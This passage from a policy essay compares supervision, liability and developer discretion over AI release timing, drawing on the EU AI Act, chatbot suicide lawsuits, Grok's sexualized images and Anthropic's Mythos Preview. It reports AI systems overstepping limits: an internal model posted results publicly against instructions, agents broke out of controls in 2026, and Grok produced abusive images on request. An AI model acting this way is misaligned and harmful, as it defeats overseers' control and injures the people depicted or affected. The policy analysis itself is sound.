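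A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the market. Their deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to act in stages:

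1. It can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or to the source code. A panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission an alert.
3. It can require the provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before that, it may open talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead.
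4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is enough to earn a fine.

A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also take the first two steps before anyone has been hurt, because a suspected breach or a systemic risk is sufficient grounds.

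The weak point is the time each step takes. The Act sets no overall deadline for moving from a request for documents to a recall, and the Commission has very little experience with these powers. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins of summer 2026 and reportedly plans formal investigations, but it has not yet used the powers to restrict a model. Until it does, earlier cases under other laws are the best guide to how quickly a government can respond to a release.

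### Four releases that drew a response

On March 30, 2023, 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit research group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to halt further commercial releases of the model. The group could not point to a particular accident and relied heavily on GPT-4's system card, in which OpenAI had described risks such as biased answers, disinformation and help with cyberattacks. It also wanted independent assessments before future releases, which would have amounted to an approval regime for a single company.

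By July the FTC was investigating OpenAI over its data security and its chatbot's false statements about people. It never ordered a halt, and GPT-4 stayed on sale until OpenAI replaced it with newer models. The complaint also shows why supporters of supervision want disclosure to be compulsory. OpenAI had published its list of risks voluntarily, and a company that sees critics use such a list against it may publish a shorter one next time.

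Italy acted much faster in the same month. On March 20, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, their payment details. Ten days later, when ChatGPT had been public for four months, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

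In April the authority set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI published clearer privacy information, gave users a way to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check. The service was back on April 28, so the order had changed the product within about four weeks of the block. The authority did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, 20 months later, and a court in Rome annulled the €15 million fine in March 2026.

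OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app for sharing realistic clips, some of them showing real people. In October it tightened some controls after complaints from actors and from the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. Six weeks after the release, Public Citizen, a consumer group, called on OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2 until it had better protection against deepfakes. The company was free to refuse, and it did not withdraw the product. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, though no regulator had ordered it to.

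The fourth case caused the most harm in the shortest time. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

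Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, about two weeks after the surge began, and Malaysia followed a day later. By then xAI had limited image generation on X to paying users, and in mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Both countries restored access within weeks, after X and xAI promised stronger safeguards. California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January and was still investigating in mid-February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The European Commission opened an investigation of X under its law on online platforms.

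The EU also amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since December 2, about eleven months after the scandal. That is quick for legislation, but the ban could not help the people in the original pictures.

In these cases the speed of the response had little to do with how bad the harm was. Italy and Indonesia could act within days or weeks because their authorities already had the power to stop a service first and argue about it afterward. The FTC would have had to build a case before it could stop GPT-4, and Public Citizen had no authority to enforce its request. This supports the part of the case for supervision that says regulators should have powers to restrict and recall systems before they need them. A law with only disclosure duties, like SB 53, leaves the state in about the same position as the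 FTC in 2023.

### Whether action comes too late

Critics object that supervision turns early users and the people around them into test subjects, and that the regulator still needs time to act after it learns of any harm.

How much this matters depends on how fast a system does harm. The damage before a regulator steps in is roughly the daily rate of harm multiplied by the days it takes to notice the problem and stop it. The estimate for Grok works out to about 270,000 sexualized images a day. At that rate, even a two-week response, which is fast for a government, comes after millions of images, and nobody can recall the copies. If a chatbot gives a few people a day wrong tax advice, a regulator that takes three months to respond lets through hundreds of errors, but the tax office can correct most of them.

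Supporters of supervision answer, in part, that regulators can act after release without waiting for harm. If a model evades its developer's controls without hurting anyone, the incident is still a warning. Aviation authorities learn a great deal from near misses, and an AI regulator could do the same if developers had to report them. SB 53 is poorly designed for this because most of its reporting duties depend on an injury or a catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and Bauer-Kahan's bill is one attempt to do so.

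Near-miss reporting works only if the developer notices the near miss and admits it. The Hugging Face case is discouraging on both points. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. If the complaint's figures are right, the public heard about only a third of the incidents that OpenAI later acknowledged to investigators. A regulator that relies on developers' reports needs some way to check them, such as access to logs, protection for employees who speak up, or reports from victims.

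For irreversible harm, such as an epidemic, the objection to relying on supervision after release holds however good the reporting system is. Some supporters of supervision allow for checks before release as well. Ziosi and colleagues expect that many governments will want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its release. The EU's rules already require testing before release, although they let the developer decide whether the results are good enough. Vehicle and medical regulators also combine permits with recalls.

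Approval before release can stop a danger that the tests reveal, but a fault that the tests miss still reaches the public. Someone then has to find it and have the power to withdraw the system. A country that chose approval would therefore still need most of what supervision requires. A country that chose supervision would need approval only for systems whose worst failures are permanent and can be detected before release.

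Supervision can also change what a developer does before release, if the developer expects the consequences to be expensive. A possible fine of 3% of turnover, or the loss of the European market, is a reason to run another month of tests, but a $1 million fine probably isn't for a company that earns more than that in a day. Fines also go to the government, and none of the laws described here compensates the women and children in Grok's pictures.

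## The case for liability in place of review

Supporters of liability would replace permits and inspections with liability for damages. They argue that a developer that must compensate everyone its system harms will hold back a product that isn't ready, without an official having to define "ready".

Suppose releasing a chatbot a month early would earn its developer $30 million, while another month of testing would cut the chatbot's expected harm from $80 million to $20 million. A developer that has to pay for all the harm saves $60 million by waiting and gives up $30 million, so it waits. If the extra month would prevent only $10 million of harm, the developer releases the chatbot early, and the public gets a useful product sooner. A regulator would need the same figures to reach the same answer, and would have to get most of them from the developer.

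In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argues for liability instead of review because, in Lyons's view, a language model's behavior is too open-ended for any official to certify it as safe. Lawsuits would show, case by case, which designs and uses injure people, and industry standards could develop from the results.

The calculation holds only if the developer pays for the harm it causes. If only one injured person in four sues and wins, the extra month of testing saves the developer $15 million instead of $60 million, and releasing early becomes more profitable.

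### What an injured person has to prove

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. Under a well-known test from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the example, a month's delay costs $30 million and prevents $60 million of expected harm, so skipping the delay was negligent. A rushed launch is direct evidence of negligence because the jury is judging the company's conduct. An email in which a manager cuts the testing schedule shows that the precaution was available and that someone decided against it.

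Under *strict liability*, the seller of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the seller was careful. In California, for example, a product has a *design defect* if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. A hurried schedule matters less here, because a chatbot's design can be defective after a year of testing or fine after a week. But an abandoned test plan may help the claimant show that the developer could have found a safer design at modest cost, such as one that reliably ends conversations about methods of self-harm.

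In a *failure to warn* claim, the claimant alleges that the seller did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. The best evidence is an internal test report, so developers have an incentive not to run tests that could be used against them. The "should have known" standard is meant to remove that incentive, but the claimant then has to prove what the missing test would have shown.

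Showing that a developer rushed a release is not enough to win any of these claims. A family that blames an injury on skipped tests has to show that testing would have found the fault, that a reasonable developer would then have fixed it, and that the fix would probably have prevented the injury.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects when a developer releases its system. In the example, $20 million of expected harm remains after the extra month. Under negligence, a developer that ran every reasonable test owes nothing for that harm and can ignore it when choosing a release date. Under strict liability, the developer pays for it, and so has a reason to wait longer or to start with fewer users. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell develops this distinction in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. The claim that liability spares everyone from judging readiness holds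 less well under negligence, because a jury must judge whether the system was ready, years later and knowing what went wrong.

### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between lawsuits and safety rules depends on four things: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. These factors lead to very different results for a chatbot that worsens a teenager's depression than for a model that helps terrorists start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

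The chatbot case favors liability because the developer knows far more than any regulator about how the product behaves. It holds the conversation logs and can test a change before making it. In the epidemic case, the developer understands the model, but the government knows more about dangerous pathogens and who is trying to obtain them.

A large developer can afford to compensate a family for a death, though a start-up that builds a companion app on someone else's model may not be able to. Nobody can pay for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million a death, close to the figures US agencies use when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules, the harm comes to $1 trillion. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose at most a tenth of that. If the chance of an attack that causes such an epidemic is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's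 expected bill is only $100 million. The threat of damages therefore gives it no reason to spend more than $100 million on prevention.

A developer can also escape a lawsuit more easily when its model helps attackers start an epidemic than when its chatbot harms a child. Parents can often read the conversations on their child's phone, and they know whose chatbot it was. After an epidemic, investigators may never learn which model was used, and the developer has no logs if the attackers ran a downloaded copy. Small harms rarely lead to lawsuits, because hardly anyone hires a lawyer over a $200 tax error.

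Even when the attacker is known, a developer can argue that the crime was someone else's. A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the company could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI also raises a First Amendment defense, which a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. An epidemic would be much harder to trace to a chatbot than a shooting by a known gunman.

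Review adds administrative costs to every release, harmless or not, while lawsuits cost nothing until someone is hurt. That favors liability for the thousands of chatbot products that never seriously injure anyone. Lawsuits are expensive, though, and sometimes overlap. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) records that in April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself proceed against OpenAI, even though the mother's estate was already suing in state court. Reviewing the handful of models that might help with a mass-casualty weapon would cost very little compared with a $1 trillion loss.

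So the conditions mostly favor liability for the chatbot and regulation for the weapon. Shavell drew a similar line in a 1983 draft of the paper, concluding that activities with "significant hazards to health or to the environment" ought to face direct constraints. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone.

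### The Character.AI and OpenAI lawsuits

The first big test of liability for a chatbot ended without a verdict. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide at 14. She alleged that a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him and argued that the companies behind it should be strictly liable.

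Character Technologies replied that strict product liability applies to tangible goods, not software. On May 21, 2025, a federal court in Florida denied the company's motion to dismiss, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The court was willing to treat the app as a product where Garcia's complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* traces this reasoning to earlier cases about addictive features of social media.

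The court assumed that the plaintiff's account was true, as courts do when ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it made no finding about what caused Setzer's death. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms or admitted liability. The case therefore ended without an appeal, leaving only one trial court's preliminary answer on whether a chatbot is a product. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects litigation to continue for a long time.

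Settlements like this are a problem for Lyons's argument because they are confidential, so the rest of the industry can't learn from them which design choices injure people. Still, developers changed their products without waiting for verdicts. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, a month after another family sued it, and Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended chats that November. Regulators and senators were also pressing both companies at the time, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone.

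The other family's case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is more directly about early release. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), his parents allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Their lawyer told Time that OpenAI did a week of testing instead of months. The family's *First Amended Complaint* also alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline and never intervened. If the family proves this, it would support a claim that OpenAI knew of the danger, whatever happened before the launch.

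Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (June 2026), filed in a related suit, repeats the accusation about the single week and alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team.

These are all allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said in its answer to the lawsuit that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating back several years before he first used it. A jury could believe everything the family says about the launch and still find for OpenAI on causation.

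No jury has heard *Raine* yet, as far as the public record shows. On February 3, 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Raine's father opposed it. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published the same day, described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

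States have also begun to sue, which matters for people who would never bring a case themselves. Eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida, which sued in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also accuse it of moving from one model release to the next with too little safety testing, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

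### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) updates product liability rules and will make claims easier for people harmed by products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive.

Character Technologies' argument about tangible goods would fail under the new rules. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that the rules cover stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, so claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognized harm to mental health. Only individuals can claim, so if an AI agent broke into a company's computers, the company would have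 to rely on other laws.

The new directive also addresses the shortage of evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use.

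A further presumption applies when a case is so technical that the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving it. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A family in the Raines' position could use the chat logs to make its claim plausible and then ask for the test records.

A developer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defense depends on the knowledge available in the world, not on what the developer knew. A company that skipped a standard test can't use it, but a company whose chatbot fell to a kind of jailbreak that nobody had imagined might be able to. The relevant time also includes any period in which the product stays under the developer's control, so once researchers publish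 a fault in a hosted chatbot, the developer can no longer rely on its earlier ignorance. Member states may withdraw the defense in some circumstances.

When methods for testing a new kind of AI are immature, many defects cannot be discovered. Under the defense, a developer that releases a system before those methods improve may not have to pay for the harm those defects cause.

### The AI LEAD bill

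In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says that AI companies often prefer "to get their product to market quickly" rather than design it for safety.

The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care in design, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express warranty, or sold a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue within four years. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that they could sue even over harm that happened before the bill became law, and questions whether that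 is fair. Retroactive liability might compensate earlier victims, but it can't make a developer delay a release that has already happened.

Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. States could therefore keep their own product liability rules. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. PolicyRisk lists the bill as introduced, and it faces the same January 2027 deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

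### Punitive damages and insurance

Courts would still be slow even if claims were easier to prove. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and two and a half years later the families suing over it are still waiting for a trial. Such delays can weaken deterrence, because a start-up may close before its first trial, and the executives who chose the launch date may have left with their bonuses. In theory, delay should matter little to a careful company, which sets money aside for claims it expects to lose.

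Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant, could make up for the payments a developer avoids when victims never sue or fail to prove causation. If a developer pays only one victim in four, awarding that victim four times their losses makes the developer pay for all the harm. Evidence of a rushed launch could decide whether a court awards punitive damages. California allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. An executive who overruled the safety staff is more likely to meet that standard than one who made an honest mistake.

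The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, so punitive damages can correct for a company's having a one-in-four chance of paying for the harm it causes, but not a one-in-100 chance. They also achieve nothing against a company that has no money left. Shavell's survey of accident law covers this second limit, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

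Compulsory insurance is the usual reply for such companies. A law could require developers to show proof of coverage before release, as most American states require of drivers. An insurer might charge about $80 million to cover the untested chatbot in the earlier example and $20 million to cover the tested one. The developer would then face the same $60 million difference, but before launch and even if it had few assets of its own. The insurer would have good reason to send its own testers, because it would lose money if it approved a dangerous product.

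Requiring insurance makes the insurer a reviewer, with some of a regulator's problems. Insurers set prices from past claims, and very few chatbot cases have reached a verdict. Car crashes are mostly independent of one another, but a single fault in a popular model can injure people everywhere in the same week, so an insurer can't rely on premiums from customers without claims to cover the rest. If no insurer will offer the required coverage, the developer can't release its system and has nobody to appeal to. Required insurance also works poorly with punitive damages, since California doesn't let insurance pay them.

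No insurer could pay $1 trillion, so neither remedy covers the worst disasters. The nearest precedent is nuclear power, where the Price–Anderson Act requires American reactor operators to carry insurance and share the cost of larger accidents up to a limit, beyond which Congress decides what to do. But those reactors also need a federal license, so liability there works alongside review. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts add punitive damages to smaller cases whenever the same conduct also risked an uninsurable catastrophe, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has the money. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and a court can estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't occur.

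Some campaigners want the courts to act before any such disaster. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies to stop them from developing AI further, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites escapes by AI agents that summer and seeks a court order instead of damages. If the groups win, a judge may have to decide what the companies must prove before they can resume work, though liability was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

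## The case for leaving the timing of release to developers

Some opponents of review would let each developer decide when its system is ready, under the same general laws as any other software company. Lyons, who would leave compensation to the courts, argues that developers have good reasons to be careful long before anyone sues. They know their own models better than outsiders do, and a bad launch loses them customers and damages their reputation. Lyons's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, without any government order, after discovering the model's hacking ability in its own tests.

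Developers do suffer when a launch goes wrong. In February 2023 Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, after an advertisement showed its new chatbot, Bard, making a mistake about a space telescope. But that mistake hurt nobody, and investors could react to it because anyone could see it, which isn't true of a fault that only the developer knows about.

People make two arguments for leaving the timing to developers. The first is about freedom to innovate, and it could hold even if early release made AI somewhat more dangerous, as long as the benefits outweighed the added danger. The second, made by OpenAI, is that early release in small steps makes AI safer. This argument depends on what developers and the public learn from each step.

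Castro applies the freedom argument to hacking. Critical systems already run on insecure code and outdated equipment, and criminals exploited them long before advanced AI. Castro would therefore leave release dates alone, repair the systems and give CAISI more money for testing, but concedes that AI has changed the economics of attacks. That matters because a hospital with a flaw that takes an expert 20 hours to exploit is in more danger once a model can exploit it cheaply, even though the hospital's software hasn't changed.

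### Release as a safety measure

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which drew public criticism in March 2025, contrasts two views of AI progress. If AI will go from solving toy problems to transforming the world in a single step, developers can only practice for that step and should treat today's systems with more caution than those systems seem to need. If AI improves steadily, experience with the current system is the best preparation for the next one. OpenAI used to hold the first view and now holds the second, which is why it believes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

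On this view, developers learn from a release how people misuse a system, and everyone else gets time to adjust. A school that has encountered a mediocre essay-writing chatbot can change its exams before a better one arrives. An earlier essay, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, adds that a gradual transition gives governments time to put regulation in place. Keeping models secret until they were perfect would also widen the gap between what developers can do and what the public is ready for.

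How much time people have to adapt depends on the speed of development, though, and release dates don't control that. Suppose a developer's models improve by 12 points a year on some scale. Monthly releases would split that improvement into 12 one-point steps, while a yearly release would deliver it all at once. The monthly schedule brings fewer nasty surprises, but people still have to absorb 12 points a year. Scott Alexander similarly objected in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, that OpenAI's reasoning doesn't support developing AI at full speed.

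Robert Trager, who studies AI governance, told Fortune (2025) that releasing AI models in steps works best when releases are very frequent and each model differs little from the last. Trager doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another.

OpenAI has since published better evidence for its argument. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff used internally for tasks lasting hours or days. The model broke limits in ways that the company's tests had not captured. In one case staff told it to post its results only on Slack, but it published them on the public code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored access for a limited group. Over the next several weeks, the company saw no serious evasion of the new safeguards.

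The episode supports the claim that use reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for early *commercial* release, since OpenAI learned this from monitored use inside the company, where it could switch the model off. Even then, OpenAI couldn't undo everything, because although it quickly withdrew the GitHub post, other programmers had already copied the method. The copying did no harm, because the method was only a faster way to train a small language model.

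For more serious errors, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects this way of learning altogether. It argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligent AI has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to prevent that. OpenAI partly agrees. It expects that some future models may be too risky to release widely, in which case it might restrict them to trusted users or release only the tools they produce. But OpenAI itself would decide when a model was too risky for wide release.

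### Showing models to the government first

A milder version of the view gives the government early warning of a release but no power to stop it. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) propose that developers voluntarily give CAISI any model with important new abilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model endangered, say, power companies or county election offices, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's director would then judge whether a significant incident was likely and imminent. If so, the director could use an existing emergency fund to help the likely targets find and repair their weak points.

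Ball and Frazier doubt that the president has legal authority to demand more than this. They expect developers to agree because no company wants to explain, after a wave of cyberattacks, why it had just avoided testing, and because cooperation makes compulsory review less likely. The second reason holds only while compulsory review remains a real possibility, so a government that promised never to require testing would remove part of the incentive to volunteer.

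The idea was already close to current practice. On the day the essay appeared, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to early testing. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that, together with Anthropic and OpenAI, this covered every major American developer. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. Loesel, who opposes compulsory review, endorsed the proposal two days later. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that Lawfare described as similar. OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that voluntary arrangements may not be entirely voluntary in practice.

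Two or three weeks is enough time to warn people but hardly enough to repair much. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reported an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, after which users still have to install the patch.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early staged release was that of GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, or to impersonate others. It published the smallest version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

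OpenAI now cites GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". But Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, argues in Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative* that the caution was justified and that the release was itself incremental, with OpenAI sharing what it learned at each stage. The monitoring can't show who is right, because we would expect an absence of misuse both if the staged release worked and if the model was never very dangerous.

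### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a harder test of developers' judgment, because outsiders confirmed that the model was dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out, with some reliability, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, it did not plan to make it generally available. WaveSpeedAI quoted the company as saying that its eventual goal was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". In May, Anthropic explained that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models.

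Anthropic's Project Glasswing program gave selected defenders a head start on attackers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, the launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA; the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

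The restriction failed on the day Mythos Preview was announced, when a small Discord group that collects information about unreleased models got into it, as The Next Web recounts from a Bloomberg report. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group guessed the model's online location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. It still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg published the story. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating access through an outside vendor's systems. A criminal group with a member at the same contractor could have done much more harm. Adding partners increases this risk, since each one brings employees and suppliers whom the developer doesn't supervise.

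### Whether defenders used the head start

Large partners that fix their own code used it well. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Palo Alto Networks shipped a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

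Open-source software, which is widely used by companies but often maintained by volunteers, did much less well. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. By May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic pointed out that its usual 90-day deadline for fixes had not yet passed and that it was probably missing some patches. It also acknowledged adding work to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem" and said some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

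The figures from the autumn are in dispute. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a critical review by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws. Garrity counted 217 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that were marked fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he complained that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes in two months.

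However, the ledger undercounts fixes. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers publish a fix, even if they never answered the report. The dashboard showed 629 patched flaws in November. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity noted the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421.

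| Open-source flaws | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed in the ledger | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

Maintainers patched 208 flaws in those two months by the dashboard's count, not 15. But their backlog of reports grew by nearly 2,800. Outsiders can't measure the repairs that partners like Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, and neither count includes them.

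Much of the delay came from checking whether the flaws were real. By October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving them to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Severity ratings were unreliable too. Of the flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers rated, the model called 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

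Glasswing didn't have enough people to check and repair code, yet Anthropic budgeted 25 times as much for model credits as for donations. Paying more maintainers might have improved safety more than finding more flaws for them to fix.

Garrity also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. That may be true, but a successful head start could also explain the low number, because most attackers didn't have the model and maintainers had patched some of the flaws before anyone published them.

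Defenders had little time. In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that downloadable models would match the leading models at finding bugs in "something like six months." It took less than five months. On August 14 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking…* (2026). Z.ai released the weights about two weeks later. Around then, fewer than a tenth of the possible flaws Anthropic had found in open-source code had reached a maintainer.

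Anthropic has since changed its own rules to fit the shorter head start. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026), Anthropic announced that it will make serious flaws public after 30 days instead of 90, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. It no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months, because once one model is able to spot a bug, other models will probably spot it soon too.

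### Rivals that don't wait

Anthropic's restraint did not bind other developers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the observation that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had launched by June, matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. If each developer decides for itself when to release, the least cautious capable developer effectively determines when attackers get a new ability.

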